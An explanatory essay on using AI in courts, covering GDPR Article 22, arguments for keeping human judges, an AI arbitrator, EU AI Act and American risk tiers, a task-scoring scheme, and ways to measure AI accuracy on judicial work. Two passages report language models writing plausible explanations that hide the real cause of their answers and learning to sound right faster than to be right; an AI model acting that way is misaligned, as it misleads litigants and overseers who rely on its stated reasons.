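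### What Article 22 of the GDPR reserves

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not guarantee a human judge, though people often cite it as if it did. Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. The court also held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, if a judge routinely adopts a machine's recommendations, the judge's signature might not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

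But Article 22 is better understood as a default rule with exceptions than as a rule that reserves decisions for humans. Article 22(2) allows an automated decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the third exception, a parliament could authorise software to decide small claims. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the result. A further rule restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records. The GDPR also doesn't cover the prosecution of crime, which has its own directive.

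A 2025 Act replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with rules that generally permit solely automated decisions if safeguards are in place. The rules keep the tighter restriction mainly for sensitive data.

| Line | What stays with a person | What software may still do | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (draft) | The final decision in every case; any assessment of bail risk | Advise on an outcome or a sentence | A rewrite of the regulations |
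| England and Wales | The outcome, the reasoning, the assessment of evidence and discretion | Prepare material that the judge then verifies | A new statement from the judges |
| Italy | Every decision on law, facts, evidence and orders | Organisational and administrative work | An Act of Parliament |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal effects, by default | Decide alone under an exception | EU legislation, or national law within the exception |

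Apart from Italy's, these rules mostly forbid software from acting alone. How much they protect therefore depends on whether the person using the software really makes the decision, which is an empirical question even when the rule itself rests on principle.

### Testing the reasons for a human judge

The argument from legitimacy starts with the law that gives judges their power. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), speaking as head of civil justice in England and Wales, calls it a "massively difficult question" whether a machine could ever be such a tribunal. The "established by law" requirement seems easier to meet than independence and impartiality, because a legislature could pass a statute, but it does prevent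 a court from handing over its power on its own initiative.

Judicial independence is the harder requirement to meet if software decides cases. A judge who rules against the government keeps the job. A ministry that chose the courts' drafting software would already have some influence on outcomes, and if the software decided cases, one update might change the ruling in every pending case. No minister has had that kind of control over several hundred judges who disagree with one another. The legislature could put the model under the judges' control, with a frozen version and a public record of changes. That would help, but it would give a few senior judges the same control over their colleagues' cases.

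Legitimacy also depends on public acceptance, and two senior English judges disagree about whether people would accept decisions made by AI. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, expects people to accept a decision against them less readily if it seems to come from a machine, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Vos thinks that younger people don't share their elders' hostility to AI decisions and don't see why ageing humans in dusty courtrooms have to deliver justice. Neither offers survey evidence. If public acceptance is the reason for keeping a human judge, a regulator should measure it from time to time instead of treating it as a principle, because public attitudes can change.

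Sumption's other argument would hold even if opinion changed. He argues that judging can't be reduced to logic, because it involves impression and moral response, and that software can't empathise with people's failings. The argument's weakness is that nobody can inspect a judge's empathy. Readers can check whether a decision takes account of the parties' circumstances, but they can do that whether a judge or a program wrote it. The argument is strongest where a moral response is part of what the court owes someone. A judge who sends a person to prison condemns them on behalf of a community the judge belongs to. Even if a flawless program chose the same sentence, it is hard to see who would be condemning the person.

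Official documents rely most on the argument from accountability. Under India's draft, an officer can't escape responsibility for a bad decision by blaming the AI's output, its opacity or a fact it invented. The English statement leaves the judge "fully accountable". But judges' accountability is already limited. In most systems a losing party can't sue a judge for getting the law wrong, and the usual remedy is an appeal, which a legislature could also provide against a machine's ruling. A human judge adds a named person whom a disciplinary body can remove for misconduct. That is a good reason to have a named person answer for every outcome, but a weaker reason to have that person decide every case. Making a judge answer for AI decisions also becomes unfair if the court's workload leaves no time to check them.

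The duty to hear the parties usually accompanies the duty to give reasons, but the two fail in different ways. Software can process every word litigants submit, but whether it has heard them depends partly on what they want, and some want to see the person who will decide their case. The Ljubljana statement of Europe's administrative judges (available from Council of Europe, 2025) describes justice as a fundamentally human-driven activity and warns against AI that offers a "simulacrum of decision-making". This concern matters most where there is a hearing, and much less in a debt claim that nobody answers, where the court already hears only the creditor.

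Reasons matter because the losing side uses them to work out whether the decision was sound and which parts to challenge. A language model's written reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which older models saw multiple-choice examples whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Judges rationalise too, and an appeal court asks whether their stated reasons support the result, not what went on in their minds. But a hidden cause in a model shared by many courts affects decisions in all of them, and in the same direction, rather than in a single judge's courtroom.

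The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* includes contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, among its eight draft principles for courts. That principle alone supports a human appeal, but not necessarily a human first decision. An appeal can correct a mistake only if someone files it. If software decides 10,000 small claims and gets 4% wrong, and one wronged party in twenty appeals, a human corrects 20 of the 400 mistakes and the other 380 stand. Human judges' first decisions also leave uncorrected mistakes, so the example doesn't show that software is worse. But it does show why a right to a human appeal is worth least to debtors and tenants without lawyers, who make up much of the caseload that courts would most like to automate.

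A court is also usually the last place to challenge a decision. Vos gives the example of a pension. The government may use AI to set the amount, but a court is the citizen's final chance to contest it. If the court used AI as well, the citizen might never reach a person who could say the rules had gone wrong. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI for courts would always guarantee effective access to a human judge. Read narrowly, that guarantee requires a human only at the final stage, and the argument from last resort supports little more than that.

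Courts develop the law as well as apply it, and Vos lists this among the reasons why humans will remain important. The argument holds even if software can write a novel ruling, because it concerns who may change the rules that people live under. A democracy has grounds for reserving that power for people it can identify, argue with and overrule by legislation. In practice, nobody knows in advance which case will matter. Much of the modern law of negligence in Britain goes back to a case brought by a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. A court that sends routine cases to software needs a way to get unusual ones to a judge, and the software would have to detect them.

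### The case for letting software decide

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, made the best-known case against human-only judging in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes a contest in which software and several competent human writers draft opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts assesses them without knowing who wrote which. He argues that if the software persuades the panel at least as well as the average human does, society should be willing to let it judge. The test considers only the quality of the opinions, regardless of how the writer arrived at them.

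Volokh's contest deals well with objections that turn out to be about quality. Someone who worries that software lacks mercy has to explain why merciful opinions from software wouldn't also win over the panel. The contest deals less well with the roof case, because an opinion may be more persuasive if it leaves out the customer's phone call in March. To notice the omission, the panel would need the whole file and time to read it. Persuasiveness is also a poor measure for language models, since developers commonly train them on human ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to sound right faster than it learns to be right. And the contest scores opinions one by one, so it doesn't measure the danger of one supplier writing all of them. An exclusion based on independence would therefore still apply even if software got a perfect result in the contest.

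Aziz Huq, another American law professor, argues against the reservation for different reasons in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considers possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, and finds that none of them supports a general right. Humans can be as inaccurate and as hard to understand as machines. The distinction between human and machine decisions is also blurry, because people choose the data, the goal and the threshold behind every machine decision. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one whose design takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

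Huq's argument against a universal right to a human decision is convincing. A person refused a parking permit probably gains more from an accurate system than from a tired official. The argument applies less strongly to courts, because it addresses government decisions of all kinds, while Vos's point about the last chance to object is specific to judges. The two positions are fairly compatible, since well-tested machines could handle much of what the state does, with a human making the final decision for anyone who disputes the result.

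Human judges are fallible, which is a serious argument against reserving decisions for them, and defenders of the reservation often pass over it. *Riddles automatons in the court*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, reports the enthusiasts' case that a language model doesn't tire by the end of the day, carry irritation over from the previous case or favour a well-known lawyer. The article replies that such a system doesn't really decide anything, because its makers settled its tendencies when they chose the training data, and the case in court only triggers the result, under rules whose basis nobody can trace. The article is right that discretion is lost, but the loss matters far more in deciding whether a parent can see a child than in calculating a court fee.

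Delay, like the fallibility of human judges, is a reason to let machines decide some cases. Vos estimates that about 15 million people in England and Wales run into a civil dispute each year, and most will never see a judge. For a tenant waiting for the return of a deposit, the alternative to a machine's decision may be a human decision in a year's time, or none. The relevant comparison is therefore between software and courts with backlogs, rather than an ideal judge without one. But delay doesn't show which cases suit a machine. Vos warns that pressure from large caseloads may push courts into machine decisions without enough thought about whether they are appropriate for the type of case. Much of the delay also comes from the work around the ruling, where a court can use software and still leave the decision to a human judge.

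These arguments reserve a fairly small core of decisions for human judges. It includes imprisonment and other decisions that condemn a person, changes to the law, and the last available ruling on a dispute about someone's rights. Rulings on contested credibility have nearly as strong a claim to be included, since nobody can measure the error rate and the person concerned is usually there to be heard. Undisputed debts have a weak claim. For decades, German courts have processed payment orders by computer without examining whether the debt is owed, and a debtor who objects can take the dispute to ordinary proceedings. This works because objecting is simple, but it would work badly for a debtor who never received the order.

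### Consent and the AI arbitrator

If people may settle or drop a claim, perhaps they may also let a machine decide it. Vos expects programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do, at first only where the parties agree, and sees personal injury compensation as a likely early candidate. Vos also insists that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation and a mature debate.

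Vos's forecast is hard to reconcile with that condition, because Vos also expects people to agree automatically once they see how much faster and cheaper the machine is. Such consent is like accepting the terms of a phone contract. A tenant who can have a machine's ruling tomorrow or a judge's in fourteen months is under pressure to choose the machine, and the court's own delay creates that pressure.

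Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute, is an easier place than the courts to try AI. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch it covered only construction disputes argued on documents alone, with no witnesses whose credibility had to be judged, and both sides had to opt in. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

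The scheme is more limited than its name suggests, which is to its credit. Each award requires both the parties' consent and a human decision-maker, so the scheme would satisfy most of the rules courts have set for themselves, including the adjudication part of India's draft. It doesn't test whether consent alone is enough to do without a judge.

After about a year, it is too early to conclude much from the results. The useful figures would be how often the arbitrator changes the draft, how often one side declines the option, and how many losers try to overturn the award. Even excellent figures would be weak evidence of how the process would work for a self-represented tenant, because they would come from businesses that chose it, often with legal advice, for disputes picked because documents could settle them. Mistakes are also harder to correct in arbitration, since American courts set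 aside awards only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include misreading a contract.

In some court cases, the parties' consent isn't enough to let AI decide. A defendant can plead guilty but can't choose who passes sentence, and parents can't bind a court to accept an AI's view of what is good for their child, because the child hasn't agreed. Where consent can work, a court that wanted to use AI on that basis could begin with disputes between businesses and let either side return to a judge after reading the AI's draft decision. It would also have to keep the ordinary queue from getting longer, so that people who decline AI aren't penalized with a longer wait.

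## Ranking the remaining tasks by risk

After a regulator has set aside the decisions reserved for judges, many tasks remain, from booking interpreters to drafting uncontested orders. Regulators sort these tasks into risk tiers because testing all of them as strictly as the most dangerous would cost too much, while testing all of them lightly would miss serious risks. Tasks in the same tier could cause similar harm and must meet the same requirements. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 American guide both offer rankings that courts can use, but they disagree on how to rank even an ordinary task like transcribing a hearing.

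### What makes court software high-risk in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, employment and justice. Point 8(a), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its current wording, covers software meant to help a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

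The wording of point 8(a) seems to require both kinds of help, but the European Commission's draft guidelines treat them as alternatives, so a tool that only interprets evidence is high-risk even if it never deals with the law. The Commission also thinks software can help a judge apply the law without recommending a result. Retrieving material alone doesn't count, so a program that finds the housing statute is outside point 8(a), while one that works out which clause covers a broken boiler is probably inside it.

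The risk class also depends on who uses the software. The Commission counts courts and judges as judicial authorities, but not the administration that manages the courts, notaries, or bodies such as data protection authorities. A court-appointed expert can act on the court's behalf, so a psychologist who uses AI to write a court-ordered report on a child may bring that software into the high-risk class. A psychologist hired by one of the parents would not, even if the judge reads both reports.

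### The four exemptions and the profiling exception

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some of the systems that point 8(a) covers. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, may treat it as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Article 6* lists.

The system may perform a "narrow procedural task", such as converting or sorting material without judging it. An example is software that extracts the names of parties and witnesses from a claim so that a clerk can send out summonses. According to the European Commission, software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because the label affects what the decision-maker reads.

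The system may improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by proofreading a judgment, as long as its changes don't affect anyone's rights.

An AI agent may look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them. For example, a court could use one to check whether one courtroom awarded far more in legal costs last year than the others. The agent may explain the discrepancy but may not propose a new result, and a person must properly review a decision before anyone changes it.

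Finally, the system may do preparatory work, such as indexing a file, that has very little influence on the later assessment. A recommendation about a particular case is too close to the decision to count as preparation. A tool that meets one of the four conditions can still lose its exemption if it feeds a larger system that shapes the ruling, as the summariser did in the roof case.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, finances or likely behaviour. Software that sorts debt claims by type would normally be exempt, but the whole system becomes high-risk if the vendor adds even a minor feature that predicts from a debtor's history whether they will turn up.

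Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must write down their assessment before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps both duties but simplifies the registration. Supervisors can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that chose the wrong class to avoid the rules. Because the provider benefits from the lighter class, a court that buys an exempt product should ask to see the assessment.

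Article 6(3) begins with a general test of whether a system poses a significant risk of harm, but the Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) observes that this seems to leave no general exemption for harmless systems. A system that meets one of the conditions, however, is exempt even if some risk remains. A tool's EU risk class therefore depends more on the kind of work it does than on how much harm it could cause.

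### What high-risk status requires

The Act allows high-risk systems but regulates their use. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, check that the product meets the Act's requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark (the EU's label for compliant products) and register it. Providers of court software normally do the compliance check themselves, without an outside tester. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no error rate. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

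A court that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer". Under Article 26, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when AI assists in a decision about them. If the system appears to pose a risk, the court must suspend it and inform the provider and the supervisor, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains. Before first use, a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the system could harm, how people can complain and what the body will do if harm occurs. A person badly affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR. These duties begin to apply to court software in December 2027.

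A court can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, by using a general product for a high-risk purpose. *Data Protection Report* counts organisations that build an agent for such a purpose as providers. A small court that sets up a general chatbot to draft rulings could therefore have to document and certify the system as if it were a software company. Courts therefore have a good reason to buy a product whose maker has already accepted these duties.

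### How the Commission sorts court tasks

The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national supervisors will probably follow the Commission's reading. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy (2026).

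The European Commission does not treat software that assigns cases to judges as high-risk if it considers only the judges' specialisms, workloads and holidays. That classification could change if the software also works out whether the court has jurisdiction, or whether one judge or a panel should hear the case. Sorting new claims into types, such as contract or inheritance, falls under point 8(a) in principle but is exempt as procedural and preparatory work. If the same software recommends whether a claim is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all, it is high-risk even if staff review the recommendation, unless the checks are purely technical.

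The risk of legal research tools also depends on what they do. A public case-law database that answers questions in ordinary language and summarises published rulings is exempt, but a tool that picks precedents to fit the judge's case is high-risk. Software that drafts a judgment is also high-risk, while software that explains a finished judgment to the public in a press release is not. A chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and required documents is also outside the high-risk category.

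The Commission treats orders for payment more strictly than most routine work. An order for payment tells someone to pay a debt they haven't disputed, and courts usually issue it without a hearing. An AI system that drafts these orders is high-risk with no exemption, even if it only combines structured data with a template, because its output is close to the decision. A conventional program that follows fixed rules written by people could produce the same order but would probably fall outside the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. A mistake in the sum would harm the debtor about as much in either case.

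### The four American tiers

American state courts have no equivalent statute, but they do have guidance. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts released *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* in August 2025. The consortium is a joint project of the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which publishes the guidance, according to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. The guidance is not lenient, even though Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in legal software.

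The guidance has four tiers:

- Minimal risk covers administrative work that people can easily check, such as summarising meetings, drafting e-mails and retrieving data from routine filings. It requires a human-on-the-loop, meaning a person who monitors the system in general without checking each output.
- Moderate risk covers work that must be accurate but doesn't interpret the law independently, such as research on a reliable platform or transcribing a recording. Here the consortium requires a human-in-the-loop, someone who checks each output and can change it before it takes effect.
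- High risk covers interpreting or applying the law in ways that could directly affect someone's rights. The examples include drafting opinions and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It also requires a human-in-the-loop, and a person must make the final decision.
- Unacceptable risk covers tasks that AI should not perform even with a person in the loop. The consortium lists automated decisions about incarceration, family relations, housing and health, and also assessing whether a witness is credible.

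According to the guidance, risk lies on a continuum, and a task's level may change as technology develops. The guidance rates five kinds of product, three of them as ranges. Drafting tools, for example, run from moderate to high depending on the document.

The guidance treats moderate-risk and high-risk tasks in much the same way. Both tiers require a human in the loop, and most of the testing requirements apply to "moderate to high" risk together. Courts should test these tools on questions and answers that several legal professionals have checked, and should set thresholds for hallucinations, which are facts or citations the software invents. The guidance doesn't suggest specific thresholds.

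The boundary between high and unacceptable risk is harder to apply. The consortium also puts a use in the top tier if an AI's first draft or assessment could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". But a judge who receives a reoffending score is supposed to take it into account, and a judge who edits a draft opinion has already read its conclusion. Two careful officials could put the same tool in different tiers if they interpret "improperly" differently.

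### Where the two schemes disagree

The table uses "probably" where a scheme doesn't name the task and its general definitions have to decide.

| Task | European Commission, draft guidelines | AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Outside the category | Moderate |
| Assigning cases by specialism and workload | Outside the category | Probably minimal |
| Answering the public's questions on a court website | Outside the category | Moderate to high |
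| Sorting new claims by type | Exempt | Probably minimal |
| Searching case law and summarising the results | Exempt | Moderate |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | High-risk | Probably high |
| Choosing precedents from the facts and suggesting how they apply | High-risk | Moderate as research, probably high if it applies the law |
| Drafting an order for payment | High-risk | Moderate to high |
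| Drafting a judgment with reasons | High-risk | High |
| Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend | High-risk, under the law enforcement heading | High |
| Assessing whether a witness is credible | Probably high-risk | Unacceptable |

The schemes are mostly similar in how they treat the work closest to the ruling, but they differ on transcription. The Commission considers whether the tool does part of a judge's thinking, which transcription does not. The consortium considers whether someone has to check the output, and a transcript needs checking because one wrong word can reverse a witness's evidence, as in the roof case.

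The same difference explains how the court chatbot is classified. If it tells a tenant that she has 21 days to appeal when she has 14, she may lose her appeal, but the chatbot stays outside the EU category because it hasn't assisted a judge. The consortium rates public-facing tools as moderate to high risk, partly because they can misinform people, so its ranking is more useful to a court here.

Both schemes may still suit their purposes. The EU class determines which legal duties apply to a product, and it would be excessive to make every maker of dictation software certify it as a judicial tool. The American tiers help courts decide how carefully to check the output. But a court would be wrong to treat "outside the category" as a finding that a tool is safe. The AI Act does not prevent a court from testing its transcription software as strictly as it likes.

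At the top of the table, the systems differ partly in where they put their prohibitions. The AI Act's list of banned practices doesn't generally cover drafting judgments or assessing witnesses. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, says the final decision must remain human, but recitals don't create duties by themselves. National law therefore has to reserve decisions for judges, as Italy's does. Not every American jurisdiction has such a law, so the American guidance combines the ranking and the prohibitions in one list.

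Neither scheme ranks an agent's permissions in any detail. The consortium considers a first draft of an e-mail minimal risk, but an agent that sends the e-mail to a party might start a deadline. The guidance warns that connecting AI tools to a court's data sources raises the risk of privacy breaches. NCSC's *Agentic AI in legal settings*, a training session, covers how to apply a tiered framework to agents and lists "silent failures" among their risks. A regulator should therefore rank the whole unit of authorisation, including the agent's tools and permissions, because the same task can belong in different tiers depending on them.

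### Six criteria that two assessors could apply

Both schemes rely on criteria that a regulator can use directly. Article 7 of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how much less power they have than the system's user, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. The consortium's tiers add how easily a person can find an error, and the Commission's test for preparatory work adds how close the output is to the decision.

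However, the Act's wording is too broad to rank court tasks. Under Article 7, a harm to fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Almost any court error can affect the right to a fair hearing, so a misspelt name on a summons and a month in prison could receive the same rating. The table below proposes narrower definitions, where 3 is the most worrying level. A regulator could change the cut-offs to suit its courts.

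| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: the worst that one unnoticed error could do to one person | Inconvenience, or a delay of under a month | Loss of money, or a longer delay | Loss of liberty, a home, contact with a child, or physical safety |
| Reversibility: what it would take to undo the harm | Court staff can correct it | A judge has to make an order | No order can undo it |
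| Ease of checking: what a reviewer needs to find an error | One document or recording, and no legal training | Several documents, or legal training | Competent reviewers with the whole file would still disagree |
| Closeness to the decision: what the output adds to the ruling | General information, or nothing | A statement about the case that the judge relies on | A proposed ruling, or part of one |
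| Ability to contest: whether the person learns of the output before it takes effect, can see the material behind it, and can object free of charge without a lawyer | All three | One or two | None |
| Number of people: how many one fault affects before the next check | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |

Scoring severity requires one more rule, because almost any error could conceivably lead to a disaster. Assessors should follow an error's consequences only until someone decides the point afresh from the original material as part of the ordinary procedure. If an agent enters the wrong hearing date and the tenant doesn't come, the judge who orders the eviction has no reason to check the date, so the eviction counts and severity is 3. Assessors shouldn't stop at a reviewer whom the court adds to check the software, in line with the Commission's rule that adding a human doesn't lower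 the class.

To estimate how many people a fault affects, assessors can multiply the cases per day by the working days between checks and by the share of cases with the fault. A human clerk can also repeat a mistake, but usually in far fewer cases, and a colleague may be doing the same task correctly.

Two officials should score each task separately and then compare scores. For example, one might give a chronology of events a 1 for closeness because it only lists dates, while the other gives it a 2 because the judge works from it. They should settle this by checking the inventory, which records who relies on each output. If officials keep disagreeing about a criterion, the regulator should rewrite its definition instead of averaging their scores.

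### Three tasks and a misleading total

A court might use software for three tasks: transcribing hearings in disputes over money, drafting orders for payment, and removing names and addresses from family judgments before the court publishes them. Suppose the court handles 20 such hearings, 400 orders and 5 judgments a day and checks the output every 20 working days. A fault in 3% of cases would affect 20 × 20 × 0.03 = 12 hearings, 240 orders or 3 judgments before the next check. For simplicity, we assume each one affects one person.

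| Criterion | Transcribing hearings | Drafting orders for payment | Removing names from family judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ease of checking | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closeness to the decision | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ability to contest | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of people | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Total with the closeness and number scores doubled | 14 | 20 | 14 |

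Some of the scores depend on how the court works. Transcription gets a 1 for contesting only if both sides receive the transcript and can play the recording before the judge rules. Orders for payment get a 2 because a debtor who has moved may never see the order. Removing names gets a 2 for checking because other details can identify someone, such as being the only dentist in a village.

A court would have good reasons to double the scores for closeness and number of people, because it cares most about the ruling and knows that software repeats its mistakes. With that weighting, transcribing a dispute about a roof and hiding the address of a woman who has fled a violent husband both score 14. A mistake in the transcript usually costs money, and an appeal can often put it right. Failing to hide the address could get the woman killed, and no court order can undo the disclosure. The total doesn't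 reflect this difference because the software scores well on criteria that have nothing to do with her safety. The Commission's scheme doesn't separate the two tasks either, since it leaves both transcription and the anonymising of judgments outside the high-risk category.

Changing the weights helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a dangerous task scores 3 on severity and reversibility and 1 on everything else, while a moderate task scores 2 throughout. Let S be the combined weight of severity and reversibility, and R the combined weight of the other four criteria. The dangerous task scores 3S + R and the moderate task 2S + 2R, so the dangerous task looks safer whenever S is less than R. With equal weights of 1, S is 2 and R is 4, and the scores are 10 and 12. The regulator could make S much larger than R, but then a fault in 240 payment orders would barely affect the total. Any weighted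 total lets a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another, and some harms shouldn't be offset this way.

### Minimum conditions for including a task

Minimum conditions avoid the problem because a task must meet each one separately, whatever its total. A court could start with these:

- The law doesn't reserve the decision for a human judge.
- Ease of checking is below 3. Otherwise nobody could show that the agent stays within an error limit, the highest error rate the regulator will accept.
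- Severity and reversibility aren't both 3, unless the court holds back every output until someone with the original material releases it.
- The person affected can contest the output in at least one of the three ways in the table, and always learns of it if severity is 3.
- The inputs don't include information that could endanger someone if the system leaked it. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts gives the identity of a police informant as an example.
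- The court has staff who can take over the cases that the agent hands back.

The regulator can then sort the tasks that pass into tiers by their worst score. Orders for payment pass, but their two 3s put them in the top tier, so they need the most testing. Transcription has no 3s and goes in a middle tier. Removing names from family judgments fails the third condition and is excluded until the court changes how it does the work. The court could restrict the software to commercial judgments in which nobody needs protection, which lowers the severity. Or it could have a clerk release each family judgment after giving the protected person a week to read it, although that depends on clerks and families catching the errors.

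Totals are still useful for deciding which task in a tier to test first, and a tool's benefits should be considered at that stage too. If courts let benefits lower a task's risk tier, those with the longest backlogs would end up with the lightest checks, because they have the most to gain from the tool. Article 7 of the AI Act includes benefits alongside harms, which makes sense for a legislature deciding what to regulate, but not for a court setting its own checks.

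The main argument against minimum conditions is that they can exclude software that does a job better than the court's staff. If clerks fail to remove an identifying detail from one judgment in 200 and software fails in one in 1,000, a court that publishes 1,000 judgments a year and refuses the software exposes about five families instead of one. A regulator should therefore compare the error rates of software and staff before it refuses. But the comparison doesn't justify dropping the condition in this example, because the court can use the software and still have a clerk release each judgment. Such a comparison would justify an exception for a task where the court can't hold the output back, such as live captions for a deaf defendant, if the alternative is a worse interpreter or none.

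## Measuring how well AI performs judicial tasks

A regulator can't compare the error rates of software and staff until it decides what counts as an error. For some tasks this is easy. A transcript either has the word the witness spoke or it doesn't, and a clerk can count the days to check a deadline. But nobody can look up the correct compensation for a broken ankle, or find out for certain whether a witness lied. To test software on those tasks, researchers need a substitute for the right answer, and every substitute is biased in some way.

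### Substitutes for the right answer

Some cases may have no right answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). In novel cases, social or technological change has produced facts that the law didn't anticipate. In imprecise cases, even agreed facts don't settle which side of a legal line the case falls on, such as whether a leak is serious enough to excuse payment. In incommensurable cases, the judge must weigh things that share no common scale, as when a court puts a sum of money on pain. For all three kinds, a test can show only how closely the software's decisions match those that certain people would have made.

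Researchers often ask a panel of experts to assess AI answers. In a study by Salinas et al. (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law (Stanford University, 2026). They flagged 3.53% of the language models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the answers by fellow professors. This is a strong result for tutoring, but it doesn't carry over to judging, because a student's question comes with no opposing party and no file of evidence.

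Experts also disagree with one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar gave the same essay scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law, while the one who gave it a 7 thought the candidate had relied on that section without naming it. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, three people scored legal reasoning for comprehensiveness. Their agreement was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A regulator that uses a panel should have its members agree beforehand on which omissions count as errors, and publish how often they still disagreed.

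Reversal on appeal is easier to measure, because courts already record it. But it covers only the cases people appeal. Suppose two courts each get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds. If half the wronged parties appeal in a commercial court and one in fifty does in a debt court, the commercial court will have 25 reversals and the debt court one. The debt court will look far more accurate only because its poorer litigants appeal less often. Appeal courts also tend to accept the first judge's view of the facts, so reversals mostly reveal mistakes of law.

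A regulator could instead give the same file to several judges and treat the majority's answer as correct. But if most of the judges make the same mistake, the software is marked wrong for avoiding it. The majority's answer may also depend on which judges are chosen. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the judges received their cases at random.

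Later events are the most objective substitute, but they are useful only for checking predictions, such as whether a defendant will come to trial, and not for judging whether a sentence was fair.

### What detained defendants can't reveal

A prediction is hard to check if the court acts on it. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 140 of them, or 20%, miss their court date. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have missed theirs, so the rate if all 1,000 had been released could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. If a tool predicted that those 300 would miss court, the court's records would be the same whether it was right about nearly all of them or very few. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

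It doesn't help much to assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and record. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. If the court assigns cases at random, both judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judge's 20 extra releases indicate how some of the defendants detained by the strict judge would have behaved. There are no observed outcomes for the 10 whom even the lenient judge detains, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate outcomes for such defendants under a range of assumptions.

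The outcomes that courts do observe contain errors too. Many studies measure reoffending by new arrests, but victims don't report every crime, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers an area has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies that measure missed court dates instead.

### Three questions about one tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are easy to confuse: how well a tool predicts on its own, whether it predicts better than an unaided person, and whether a person decides better with the tool than without it. A tool that does well on one may not do well on another. It might predict missed court dates fairly well, but not as well as judges do. It might also predict better than judges but leave their decisions unchanged because they ignore it.

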